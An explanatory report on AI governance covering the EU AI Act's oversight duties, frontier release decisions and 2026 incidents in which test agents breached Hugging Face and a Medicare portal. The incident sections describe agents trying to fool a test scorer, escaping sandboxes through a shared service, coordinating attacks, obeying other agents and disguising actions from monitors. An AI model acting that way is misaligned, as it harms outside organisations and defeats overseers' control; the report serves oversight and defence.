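Erpenbach proposes "functional continuity review", in which a company regularly checks that an AI system still influences the same decision and carries the same risk as when the company approved it. Major updates, changes of supplier and new connections to other software could reopen the approval. She argues for this without data on how often approvals go out of date. Her proposal also depends on someone deciding which changes are major. Boeing employees illustrated this difficulty in 2013, when they planned to present a new function as an addition to an old one.

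A board can reduce that discretion by naming changes that always require a new review, however small the project team thinks they are.

| What to compare with the approved version | MCAS | A similar problem with the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions of use | From high-speed turns to low-speed flight as well | From the retailer's own goods to holidays as well |
| Largest single action | From about 0.6 to 2.5 degrees | From $600 to $2,500 |
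| Evidence needed before acting | From two kinds of signal to one | From an order record and proof of return to the order record alone |
| Repeated actions | Could start again after each correction | Can pay several refunds on one order |
| What the people who override it know | Pilots' manual did not mention MCAS | Reviewers do not know that the limit has risen |

If any row changed, the system would keep running under its old limits until someone outside the project repeated the tests for failures and human reaction times. The board would receive a short list of these changes and of any test with a catastrophic result. Directors should also ask internal audit to check the list against the software, since a manager who wants to avoid a review has a reason to leave something off.

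As with a chief executive's certificate, technical staff could rerun the tests after each update. They would then send the board only the changes that increase what the system can do, remove a safeguard or make it harder for a person to step in.

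## Intended purpose and human oversight in the EU AI Act

Under the European Union's AI Act, a company that gives a high-risk use to an AI system that wasn't previously high-risk can take on the developer's legal duties, even if it doesn't change the code. Boeing made a similar change of use when it extended MCAS to low-speed flight without properly reassessing it.

The Act came into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. Its heaviest duties cover *high-risk* systems. These include AI used as a safety component in certain regulated products, such as lifts and medical devices. They also include AI used for the sensitive purposes listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, credit checks and pricing life and health insurance (Legal 500, *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus*, 2026).

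Whether a system is high-risk depends largely on its *intended purpose*. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) quote the legal definition, which is the use the provider intends, including its "specific context and conditions". The provider sets this purpose through its instructions, sales material, public statements and technical documents. The intended purpose therefore limits the domain the system is meant for, and a carelessly worded advertisement can widen that domain.

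### What the provider must state

Article 9 requires the provider to manage risks throughout the system's life. The provider must consider normal use and any misuse it can reasonably foresee, reduce the risks, and judge whether those that remain are acceptable. It must also test the system against metrics and probability thresholds that it set beforehand.

Article 13 requires the provider to supply instructions for use that state the system's intended purpose, its expected accuracy and any known circumstances that could make it dangerous. The instructions must also describe the human oversight measures.

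Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers human oversight measures. The provider builds some into the system and leaves others for the deployer to carry out. The people who oversee the system must be able to understand its limits, spot anomalies, interpret its output and stay aware of automation bias. They must also be able to "disregard, override or reverse" an output, and to halt the system safely with a "stop" button or similar procedure (European Commission, *Article 14*).

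The Act's introductory notes also call for built-in limits, where appropriate, that the system cannot override (Mishcon de Reya, *Recital 73*). Such limits work even when no one is paying attention. For example, the retailer's payment system rejects any refund above $600.

### What the deployer must do

The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the deployer's main duties. The deployer must follow the instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If it controls the input data, it must make sure the data suit the system's intended purpose. It must also keep the system's logs for at least six months and tell people when a system on the Annex III list helps make decisions about them.

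The deployer also monitors the system. If it has reason to think the system may present a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay. A deployer therefore can't defend itself by saying that it followed the instructions.

Companies may organise the oversight as they like. The overseer could be a senior specialist or a junior employee, as long as they have real authority and the training to use it. Banks and other financial institutions can meet the general monitoring duty by complying with the governance rules in EU financial law.

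### A chatbot that screens job applicants

Suppose a German manufacturer with 4,000 employees subscribes to a general chatbot so that staff can draft emails and summarise reports. The vendor's contract, instructions and advertising exclude hiring and other high-risk uses, so the chatbot is not high-risk. A recruitment manager then receives 3,000 applications for a graduate scheme. She prompts the chatbot to score each CV out of ten, and her recruiters read only those that score seven or more.

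Filtering job applications is on the Act's Annex III list of high-risk uses. The Act exempts some minor or preparatory tasks, but not when the system profiles people, as this one does by scoring applicants. The system is high-risk even though a recruiter chooses whom to hire. The law firm Arthur Cox reads the draft guidelines as saying that human involvement doesn't affect whether a system is high-risk, because it cannot change the system's intended purpose.

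The manufacturer has made a system high-risk by changing its purpose, so Article 25 treats the manufacturer as the provider. It now needs a risk management process, technical documentation and a quality management system. It must assess whether the screening tool meets the Act's requirements, sign a declaration that it does and register the tool in an EU database. The manufacturer also has the deployer's duties because it uses the tool.

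It would struggle to do much of this, because it doesn't know how the vendor trained or tested the chatbot. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a set of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus, requires the original provider, here the vendor, to share documentation, known limitations and technical access with the new provider. This duty does not apply if the original provider has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one.

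The vendor's documents therefore strongly affect the manufacturer's position. The draft guidelines would treat a general-purpose system as high-risk from the start if its provider presents it as broadly useful and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. An exclusion in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising promotes those uses.

| How the vendor describes the system | Provider of the screening tool, under the draft guidelines | What the vendor owes the manufacturer |
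|---|---|---|
| Useful for any business task, with no consistent exclusion of hiring | Vendor | Everything a provider owes a deployer |
| Terms exclude hiring, but a sales video shows it ranking CVs | Vendor | Everything a provider owes a deployer |
| Every document excludes high-risk uses | Manufacturer | No duty to help |
| Sorts customer emails, with no warning against high-risk changes | Manufacturer | Documentation, known limitations and technical access |

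The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. The Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of 2026, according to the newsletter *EU AI Regulation Decoded* (2026). In mid-November, Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026) still called the guidelines a draft.

### The decision that made the manufacturer a provider

The manufacturer became a provider when its recruitment manager decided that the chatbot's score would determine which CVs a recruiter read. Subscribing to the chatbot and using it for emails had not made the company a provider.

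In most companies a recruitment manager would make that decision alone. Shortlisting is part of her job. The company was already paying for the chatbot, so its lawyers had no new purchase to examine, and writing a prompt in plain English doesn't take an engineer. Here a manager, rather than a developer, set company policy by choosing the number seven and typing one sentence into a chat window.

Her lack of technical involvement probably would not matter. In November 2026 the Commission published final guidelines on a different part of the Act, its transparency rules. According to the law firm Jones Walker's *Label Me This* (2026), they define a deployer as whoever takes responsibility for deciding to deploy a system and for how it is used, which does not necessarily require technical control. If the manufacturer had hired a recruitment agency and let it decide whether to use AI, the agency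 would probably be the deployer instead.

It is less clear how much a company has to do before it has changed a system's purpose. A recruiter who asks the system which of two CVs is better written has done much less than a manager who uses it to filter 3,000 applications. The Commission's separate guidelines on Article 25 were still in development in June, according to *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE.

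The manufacturer does not have to wait for them. It can forbid staff to use a general AI tool for anything on the Annex III list without the accountable executive's approval, and train managers to recognise those uses. At the retailer, the chief executive must approve any widening of the refund agent's domain boundary. A change that makes the manufacturer a provider deserves at least that much scrutiny, because it brings duties that no recruitment manager has the budget or authority to meet.

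### No override threshold

The Act gives people the power to override a high-risk system but doesn't specify how likely or serious an error must be to justify doing so. The closest it comes to a number is a rule for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. With some exceptions, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

The AI Act requires providers to set thresholds for their tests, but it does not expressly require deployers to set any for overriding or stopping the system. A single threshold would not suit every system, because missing a tumour on a scan does far more harm than missing a promising graduate. But lawmakers could have required each deployer to choose its own, as the American market access rule does with brokers.

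At the manufacturer, suppose the chatbot passes 400 CVs and rejects 2,600, and that 4% of the rejected applicants, or 104 people, deserved an interview. The recruiters can override any score, but they will never do so for those 104 because they read only the CVs that passed. If a recruiter spends three minutes on each CV, checking every rejection would take 130 hours. Checking a random sample of 250 would take twelve and a half hours, and the sample should include about ten of the 104. The Act doesn't specify who must decide whether ten is too many.

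Some providers could themselves supply a numerical threshold for referring cases to a person. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) describes conformal prediction, in which the system offers a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, say 95%. The system proceeds alone if the set has only one answer, and a person chooses if it has several. The chosen probability therefore sets the threshold, and raising it sends more cases to people.

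### No named director

The Act places its duties on "providers" and "deployers", which in a business normally means the company. It comes closest to individual accountability in its rules for providers. Article 17 requires a provider's quality management system to set out the responsibilities of management and other staff, and the declaration that a system complies must give the name and function of the person who signs it. But the Act sets no minimum seniority for the signatory, so a compliance officer could sign, which would not be enough for an American broker.

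Deployers have even fewer duties of this kind. Before using a high-risk system, some must assess its effect on people's fundamental rights and describe the internal governance that would apply if something went wrong. This duty applies to public bodies and to companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance, but not to ordinary private employers. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission is taking comments on a draft template for these assessments until 15 January 2027.

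The manufacturer would therefore have to write down its managers' responsibilities for the screening tool only because it had become a provider, probably by accident. If it had bought a specialist recruitment tool, it could have remained a deployer, with no duty to write them down. The EU is more specific with developers of the most powerful general models. Their code of practice requires them to allocate responsibilities for risk and requires their management bodies to oversee the resources for carrying these out, according to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026).

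### Would Article 14 make oversight effective?

A company could give its staff every power in Article 14 and still get poor oversight. Sterz and colleagues argue that a person can reliably reduce a system's risks only if that person has the power to change what happens, enough knowledge of the situation, control over their own actions and the right intentions. They consider these conditions a more practical test than the Act's own provisions. Applying the test to the manufacturer reveals several weaknesses.

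| Condition | Where the Act addresses it | How it could fail at the manufacturer |
|---|---|---|
| Power to change the outcome | Override and stop powers; authority for overseers | Recruiters never see the rejected CVs |
| Knowledge | Understanding of limits; instructions for use | The vendor's instructions don't cover hiring |
| Self-control | Awareness of automation bias; support from the deployer | A recruiter stops concentrating after 200 CVs |
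| Right intentions | No express requirement | A recruiter earns a bonus for filling posts quickly |

The last row matters because the Act, like the American rules for health insurers, does not expressly limit staff targets such as the 1% target that UnitedHealth allegedly set.

Sterz and colleagues describe the evidence on human oversight as mixed, which fits the experiments on hiring, bail and medicine. Article 14 is right to mention automation bias, but making people aware of the bias does not remove it.

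*Exploring Article 14 of the EU AI Proposal* (2022) criticized the draft law for putting little emphasis on the overseers' responsibilities. The final Act addresses this point, whether or not the criticism influenced lawmakers. It requires deployers to give overseers competence, training, authority and support, which should help with the first two conditions in the table. Nobody can yet measure how much the rules help, because they do not apply until late 2027.

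### Dates and penalties after the Omnibus

High-risk duties were due to begin in August 2026 for the Annex III list and in August 2027 for regulated products. The Omnibus, which came into force on 27 July 2026, moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The new dates are fixed, so the duties will begin even if the standards are late again. The amendments do not change Articles 9, 13, 14 or 26.

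A transitional rule gives companies a reason to launch high-risk systems early. If a system is on the market or in use before the high-risk rules start to apply to it, the Act generally covers it only once its design changes significantly. The manufacturer might therefore keep its screening tool outside the rules by launching it in November 2027. But chatbot vendors often replace the underlying model, and a replacement could count as a significant change. The timing of the vendor's update would then determine when the manufacturer takes on a provider's duties. Systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design has not changed.

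The Act's largest fines, up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, are for practices it bans, such as social scoring. Deployers that breach their duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher, according to the compliance website Agent Liability EU. Providers face the same maximum. The Omnibus extended these fines to vendors that fail to give a new provider the help they owe. For small and medium-sized companies, and now for somewhat larger "small mid-caps", the maximum is the lower of the two figures.

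If the manufacturer has a turnover of €800 million, the company could be fined up to €24 million. The recruitment manager who wrote the prompt and the directors who never asked what staff were using the chatbot for would owe nothing under these rules.

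## AI agents that left their authorised scope in 2026

The German manufacturer's chatbot began screening job applicants because a manager gave it a new use. An AI agent can go beyond its approved use without anyone deciding that it should, because it chooses its own steps. In June and July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into an Australian government website and into Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody at OpenAI had told them to attack either. Anthropic, a rival developer, disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during tests.

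### What OpenAI had asked its agents to do

The Hugging Face breach began with ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. Each agent received a program to attack inside a *sandbox*, an isolated virtual computer. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents were not supposed to reach the internet or communicate with one another. They could get software they needed from an internal service that many sandboxes shared. OpenAI had also run the models without some of the safeguards used in its public products, to measure everything the models could do.

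From 8 July the agents reached the internet through the shared service. Between 11 and 13 July they entered Hugging Face's systems, partly with login credentials that others had left exposed online, and copied private code and data.

OpenAI let three outside researchers study the agents' behaviour. Two came from METR, which tests advanced AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. The researchers took no payment, but they had only six days at OpenAI, and the company could remove non-public information from their account. They did not examine how OpenAI had handled the incident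 or whether its planned remedies would work.

The agents were trying to cheat on the test. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board came from those 198. Many agents had worked out how to produce the correct answers without doing the work, but they expected an automated scorer to check their method, so they searched Hugging Face for clues about how to fool it. OpenAI's scorer did not check the method, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

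The objective contributed to the breach because it gave the agents an incentive to produce an answer but none to report that a task was impossible. If the test had accepted "no solution found" as a valid result, fewer agents would probably have looked for another way to pass.

The Australian agent had the more ordinary task of researching medical spending. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), it first tried and failed to get non-public data from a government health institute. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI found no sign that the agent had seen patients' records. A request to research medical spending does not list the permitted sources, and the agent treated non-public data as one more source.

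### Limits that software enforced and limits that it did not

| Limit on the ExploitGym agents | How OpenAI applied it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| No internet access | Network controls | Agents got out through the shared service |
| No contact between agents | Separate sandboxes | Agents left messages in the shared service |
| Attack only the assigned program | Implied by the task | Agents noted that Hugging Face was out of scope and carried on |
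| No dangerous hacking | Software that blocks it for customers | OpenAI had switched this off for the test |
| Stop the test if something goes wrong | Judgement of on-call staff | Staff let a test continue on 27 June |

The third row shows that an implied limit may do little to restrain agents. One agent wrote in its reasoning that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" and then returned to its goal. Of 533 agents active on the message board while the attack was growing, more than 90% joined the attack.

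Written instructions seemed to make breaches less frequent. OpenAI later repeated the test with the standing instructions and software that its coding product uses, and in preliminary experiments the agents' tendency to break into outside systems fell to less than 1% of its earlier level. At 1%, seven of the 700 attackers would have remained. That might still have been enough, because a single agent found the Hugging Face credentials and posted them for the others. A working control is still needed to limit how far a breach can go.

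The first two rows are more troubling because OpenAI had enforced those limits and they still failed. It had blocked the direct routes out of the sandbox but left open a shared service that could reach the internet.

An enforced limit can also be missing without anyone noticing. Anthropic's Claude models breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations that dated back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The models were Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model, and a malicious software package that Mythos 5 published ran on 15 systems. A test like this is valid only if the isolation works. Staff should try to break out of the sandbox before each run and again while the agents are working, because a correct setting may not stay correct.

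### Why an agent is harder to bound than a scoring model

Zillow could have capped the number its pricing model produced, but an agent has no single output to cap because it chooses a sequence of actions. A limit on one action may lead it to try another. OpenAI reported that its earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they hit a barrier, whereas a newer one often kept trying, including by looking for ways to act outside its sandbox.

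An agent's boundaries are harder to define when it can find passwords, because each login gives it every permission attached to that account. The agent may also harm people who have no relationship with its owner. Unlike a bank's borrowers, who apply for their loans, Hugging Face and the Australian government had not agreed to take part in a test.

The risk also grows with the number of agents, and OpenAI launched tens of thousands for these experiments. If only one agent in 1,000 looks for a way out, that is 20 among 20,000. If one of them succeeds and leaves a note, the other 19,999 no longer need to find the way out themselves. An error rate measured on agents working alone would badly underestimate this risk. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to join the message board when it gave them more computing effort for reasoning, so a long run is riskier than a short one.

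### Warnings that did not stop the test

OpenAI had several chances to intervene. In late May an internal team saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the shared service to exchange messages and move through the network. The on-call staff advised that the run could continue.

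A week later the agents' activity overloaded the service and shut it down. OpenAI rebuilt it, fixed the flaw it had found and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July. The agents regained internet access the next day. OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board or understand its significance.

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an autonomous agent had attacked it, but it did not know whose agent it was. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether its own data was safe. After another alarm on 19 July, OpenAI's staff discovered within about a day that their own agent was responsible, and OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July.

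Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that OpenAI had missed several warnings and failed to act on them. Some of those warnings are clearer in hindsight. The alarm of 27 June is harder to excuse, because the responders had already established that the agents were communicating through a channel that OpenAI had not given them, but they had no stop threshold that this finding would trigger. Knight Capital's technicians also searched for the cause of a fault while the system kept running, but they had 45 minutes, compared with OpenAI's two weeks.

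OpenAI's technical report doesn't name anyone who approved running the July test with reduced safeguards, although the test's conditions determined how much harm the agents could do. The report describes a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff, which judges whether safeguards are adequate and advises the company's leaders, and a board committee that oversees safety and security. Both helped review the remedies, but the report doesn't describe either one approving the test's conditions.

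### The Medicare delay and the Sydney hearing

OpenAI discovered the Medicare breach while searching its records after the Hugging Face attack. Its security team had documented the breach by 12 August, but OpenAI did not tell the Australian government until 10 September, 83 days after the breach. It emailed an address that accepts security tips from the public. Staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, opened the email almost 36 hours later, and the prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after OpenAI sent it.

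Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October. Chief executive Sam Altman had declined to appear, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*. Kwon called the breach accidental and "not super sophisticated". When asked why the company had not gone straight to ministers, he said staff had thought of it as a technical matter and wanted to contact their technical counterparts, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*.

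His answer suggests that OpenAI had no rule that senior executives must deal with a breach of a foreign government's systems. Security engineers routinely email each other about software flaws, and an outsider who notices one can reasonably report it to a public inbox, but here OpenAI's own agent had used the flaw to take files. Cruise's staff made a related mistake in 2023 when they prepared to explain the first collision but left regulators to notice the dragging themselves.

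Kwon promised that OpenAI would now notify affected organisations at once, even with partial information. He said the company had told the New South Wales government within 48 hours about a further breach because it had begun to monitor models in real time during tests. He also supported a legal duty to report such incidents. Anthropic's head of safeguards told the same hearing that his company had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar breach in Australia.

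The Australian government set up a taskforce on the breaches, and by December the incident had strengthened its case for an AI safety law in 2027. In the United States, Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement before it knew who was responsible. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* said it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint.

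### Two pauses and a new rule for stopping

Immediately after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI stopped some research in which its most advanced models could run code. Fortune (2026) reported on 18 August that the company had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. In this kind of training, a model repeatedly attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying its largest planned run would stay on hold while it tested its safeguards on smaller runs. OpenAI later stated in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the hold had ended on 28 August.

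The second pause came in September, when a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and separately cancelled the release of one, GPT-6.1 Astra. The pause lasted 11 days and ended on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

During those 11 days, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its new sandboxes. The agents found unknown flaws and escaped to the live internet, and OpenAI then fixed the flaws. *Securing our frontier model training environment*, which OpenAI published on 23 October, describes training its models in an offline environment. It reports that the company found no route to the internet that agents could easily use while hiding from its monitors.

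OpenAI tested its own repairs and decided for itself when to resume training. In a separate pilot review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research had found a weakness that could have left hundreds of an agent's actions unmonitored. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had fixed every weakness affecting the safeguards in its products, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

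OpenAI also changed when staff must pause an agent's activity. In June, the on-call staff needed a reason to stop the test. Automated monitors now read the agents' reasoning and actions, and are meant to alert staff within 30 minutes of finding something worrying. If the on-call staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

An hour may still be too long, because the agents posted an average of more than 500 messages and files an hour in July. OpenAI is working on software that would end a test if nobody answers the alarm, which would help overnight. The company estimates that its new monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach, but it made that estimate after studying what the agents had done.

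The company has promised to clarify who may pause a test, isolate a system, notify outsiders and approve a restart. The technical report lists these decisions but not which executive will make each one.

### Developer, tester and deployer

In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI had built the model, designed the sandbox and run the test, so it alone was responsible for the experiment. But several outsiders had made the attack easier. Hugging Face's users had left credentials in public, a supplier's software contained unknown flaws, and a customer of the cloud company Modal had left a service open to anyone. Modal's chief technology officer, quoted in Willison (2026), stressed that the customer had left the service open and that Modal's own platform had not been breached.

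These facts may affect who pays for the damage, but they do not expand what OpenAI's agents were permitted to do. A company that releases an agent into a network has to assume that some people on it will be careless.

Computer-crime laws usually depend on what a person meant to do, so they are hard to apply here, where no employee meant to break in. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent. A duty to contain the agent, like a broker's duty to block orders above its limits, would avoid the question of intent because a regulator would only have to show that the controls were inadequate.

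Responsibility is harder to assign when a developer hires a contractor to test its model. The developer can argue that the contractor set up the network, the contractor can reply that nobody warned it how hard the model would try to escape, and both might be right. Their contract should therefore state who checks that the model is isolated, who monitors the test, who may stop it and who informs any victims. The developer should have final responsibility for stopping the model, because it knows from other tests how the model behaves and can withdraw access everywhere at once.

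OpenAI argues that the safeguards in its products would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the tests it reviewed. If that is correct, a retailer that deploys a finished agent and keeps those safeguards on has a fair claim against the developer when they fail. But if the retailer switches them off, or gives its refund agent an administrator's password, it has itself made the agent more dangerous.

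The parties can't settle these arguments if only one holds the records. METR has called for independent investigations of such incidents. According to The Decoder, investigators would determine which safeguards were active, whether training had rewarded the misbehaviour and whether the developer's remedies would address the cause. METR concedes that a full inquiry could take weeks or months. The six-day study of the Hugging Face attack answered some questions about behaviour but left out the decisions of OpenAI's staff, which a board would most need to know about.

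### Writing down an agent's scope

IMDA, the Singapore regulator, has a voluntary framework that asks organisations to limit an agent's tools and data before deploying it and to choose when a person must approve its actions. American banks have less direction because their regulators' joint guidance does not cover agents. The table applies the report's five decisions to a hypothetical cyber test like OpenAI's.

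| Term | Decision it belongs to | Entry for the test (illustrative) | Who approves it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted targets | Domain boundary | The assigned program; software blocks every other address | Accountable executive |
| Tools and credentials | Domain boundary | One login per agent, which expires with the run; no shared services that can reach the internet | Accountable executive, after a check by security staff |
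| Spending | Domain boundary | $200 of computing per task | Accountable executive |
| Duration | Validity condition | Six hours, or until an isolation check fails | Accountable executive |
| Irreversible actions | Override threshold | No publishing, deleting or creating accounts without a named person's approval | Accountable executive |
| Person who can stop it | Accountability | The engineer on call, without asking anyone; only the accountable executive may restart it | Chief executive |

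The specification also needs to cover the objective, so that the system is rewarded for reporting honestly that a task has no solution. The board can rule that no test may affect an outside organisation and require a report within a day if one does. Directors need no technical knowledge to set that rule, as with Boeing's sensors.

A list of permitted tools is useful only to the extent that the company knows what each tool can reach. OpenAI had approved the shared service for a sensible purpose, but the agents found other uses for it. Security staff should therefore trace every connection a tool has and treat those connections as part of the agent's scope.

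### Functions that stay with people

No one could have read and approved 500 messages an hour. Two papers from 2026 try to establish which functions an organisation can automate. In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, Ghanem (2026) opposes a blanket requirement for human oversight. He points to a 2025 competition in which automated systems, with no human help allowed, found 54 of 63 flaws that the organisers had planted in software. He reserves three functions for people: deciding what the system should do, answering for the result and halting the system as a last resort.

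For everything else, Ghanem would weigh an action's consequences, whether anyone can reverse it, how urgent it is, how easily someone can check it and whether an attacker might be interfering. Suspending a suspicious test is urgent and easy to reverse, so software can do it without waiting. An executive should decide what to tell a foreign government about a breach, because that is neither urgent nor easy to reverse.

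Ghanem also warns against relying on one AI model to watch another. If an agent leaves its scope in 2% of tasks, a monitor misses 10% of the violations that staff plant as a test, and the two fail independently, then 0.2% of tasks will contain a violation that nobody catches. But a monitor built from the same model family may overlook the violations the agent is most prone to. If it misses 40% of the agent's own violations, the figure rises to 0.8%. Ghanem hypothesises that such models fail together across building, defending and testing software, but nobody has yet measured this for all three. A company can measure it for its own monitor by comparing the miss rate on planted violations with the miss rate on the agent's own.

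*The Ineliminable Anchor* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adds that a monitor cannot always tell from an agent's records whether the agent has kept to its goal, because faithful and unfaithful runs can leave the same records. The Hugging Face agents' behaviour gave this argument some practical support. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had successfully disguised actions in about 7% of the transcripts examined, though only on a small scale. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it saw altered the logs its monitors use. Either way, a company should compare an agent's transcript with records the agent cannot edit, such as network logs kept on a separate system.

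Li and colleagues also calculate how far apart checks can be. If each step is correct with probability p, then a stretch of L steps is entirely correct with probability at least

p^L

With p at 95%, a run of 13 steps has a 51% chance of being error-free, and a run of 14 has a less than even chance. An organisation that wants at least even odds of no errors between checks therefore has to check at least every 13 steps. Over 100 steps with no checks, the guaranteed chance of an error-free run is 0.6%. With eight checks, each correcting 99% of the errors that reach it, the chance that at least one check lets an error through is at most 3.8%.

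The formula works only if p stays the same however long the agent has been working. OpenAI's agents tended to try riskier methods the longer they were stuck, so a figure measured on short, solvable tasks would be too optimistic for them. A check after 13 steps also comes too late if the agent deleted a database at step four, so the researchers want an additional check before any irreversible action.

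In their scheme, only the person or institution in charge may change an agent's goal. The Hugging Face agents took instructions from one another. One hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems because its task did not cover them, and another posted "GO" on the message board and set a six-minute deadline. An agent's written scope should therefore state whose approval counts. The software that releases a restricted action should accept approval only from that person's own account, which no agent can use.

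## Who decides whether a frontier model is released

The agents that broke into Hugging Face and the Medicare portal were still in testing. Once a company releases a model, customers can build their own agents on it, so a fault or dangerous skill that the company missed can affect far more people. OpenAI and Anthropic have each published rules for deciding when a *frontier model*, one of the most capable general AI models of its time, is safe enough to release. In 2026, OpenAI released a model that had reached the highest danger level in its rules, then held back the next one for a different reason. That same year, Anthropic withdrew a promise to stop training models if it could not make them safe.

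### How a capability threshold works

A *capability threshold* describes something dangerous that a model might be able to do. If a model can do it, the company must have certain protections in place before going further.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, "High" and "Critical", in each of three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. A "High" model could significantly increase an existing risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI may not release such a model until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A "Critical" model could create a new kind of threat, so it also needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to sell it.

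In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended systems without human help. It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on such systems when given only a broad goal.

OpenAI's staff first run automated tests, each with a preset score that indicates the model may have crossed a threshold. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of senior staff, reviews the results and can ask for deeper tests by human experts. The group uses "holistic judgment" as well as the scores to assess whether the model has crossed a threshold. If it has, staff write a second report that lists the ways the model could cause severe harm, the safeguard against each and the evidence that the safeguard works.

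A capability threshold is therefore much looser than the refund agent's stop threshold. The refund agent stops when 1.5% of unreviewed refunds are wrong, but a model that crosses a capability threshold can continue if somebody at the company decides the safeguards are good enough.

### The chief executive's decision at OpenAI

At OpenAI, the chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he designates decides whether to release a frontier model. The Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, but the chief executive may reject them or decide without the group. Under the 2011 bank guidance, people who check a model need enough influence to get it changed. OpenAI's chief executive appoints the group's members, for one-year terms, and its chair, so they may have to contradict the person who appointed them. Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, so they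 may at least find out if he has overruled it.

OpenAI's board may reverse the chief executive's decisions. Its Safety and Security Committee, part of the board of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, may review decisions and demand reports. OpenAI said in September 2024 that the committee could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. In October 2025 Delaware's attorney general, who was reviewing OpenAI's restructuring, obtained a commitment that the committee could halt a release even if the company's own thresholds allowed it.

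However, the framework does not require the committee to vote before a release, so directors can use this power only if they learn of a problem in time. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a safety review each time a model moves from research to internal use and then to the public. OpenAI writes only that the advisory group and the committee "may" be involved in these decisions.

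The framework also makes the chief executive responsible for accepting whatever risk remains after the safeguards. Under the Financial Stability Board's code, a bank's board approves the total risk in advance. OpenAI's directors can reverse the chief executive's decision, but the framework does not require them to set a limit before he makes it.

### Anthropic's officers, board and Trust

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which applied until February 2026, put an employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer in charge of carrying out the policy. This officer and the chief executive decided whether a model had crossed a threshold and whether its safeguards were adequate. They then informed the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

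The Trust is an independent body whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic. It chooses some of the company's directors, and Anthropic designed the arrangement so that the Trust would eventually choose a majority. The Trust therefore influences who oversees the chief executive, but it does not normally approve individual releases.

According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, version 3.0 requires the Trust's approval only when Anthropic's decision to proceed rests partly on *marginal risk*, the argument that releasing a model adds little danger because competitors already sell similar ones. The board must also approve in that case. Since version 3.2, which took effect in April 2026, the Trust can also request an outside review of Anthropic's risk reports and approve the choice of reviewers (Anthropic, 2026, record of changes).

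| Role | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Proposes | Safety Advisory Group | Staff who prepare the capability and safeguard reports (version 2.2) |
| Decides | Chief executive or a person he designates | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer (version 2.2) |
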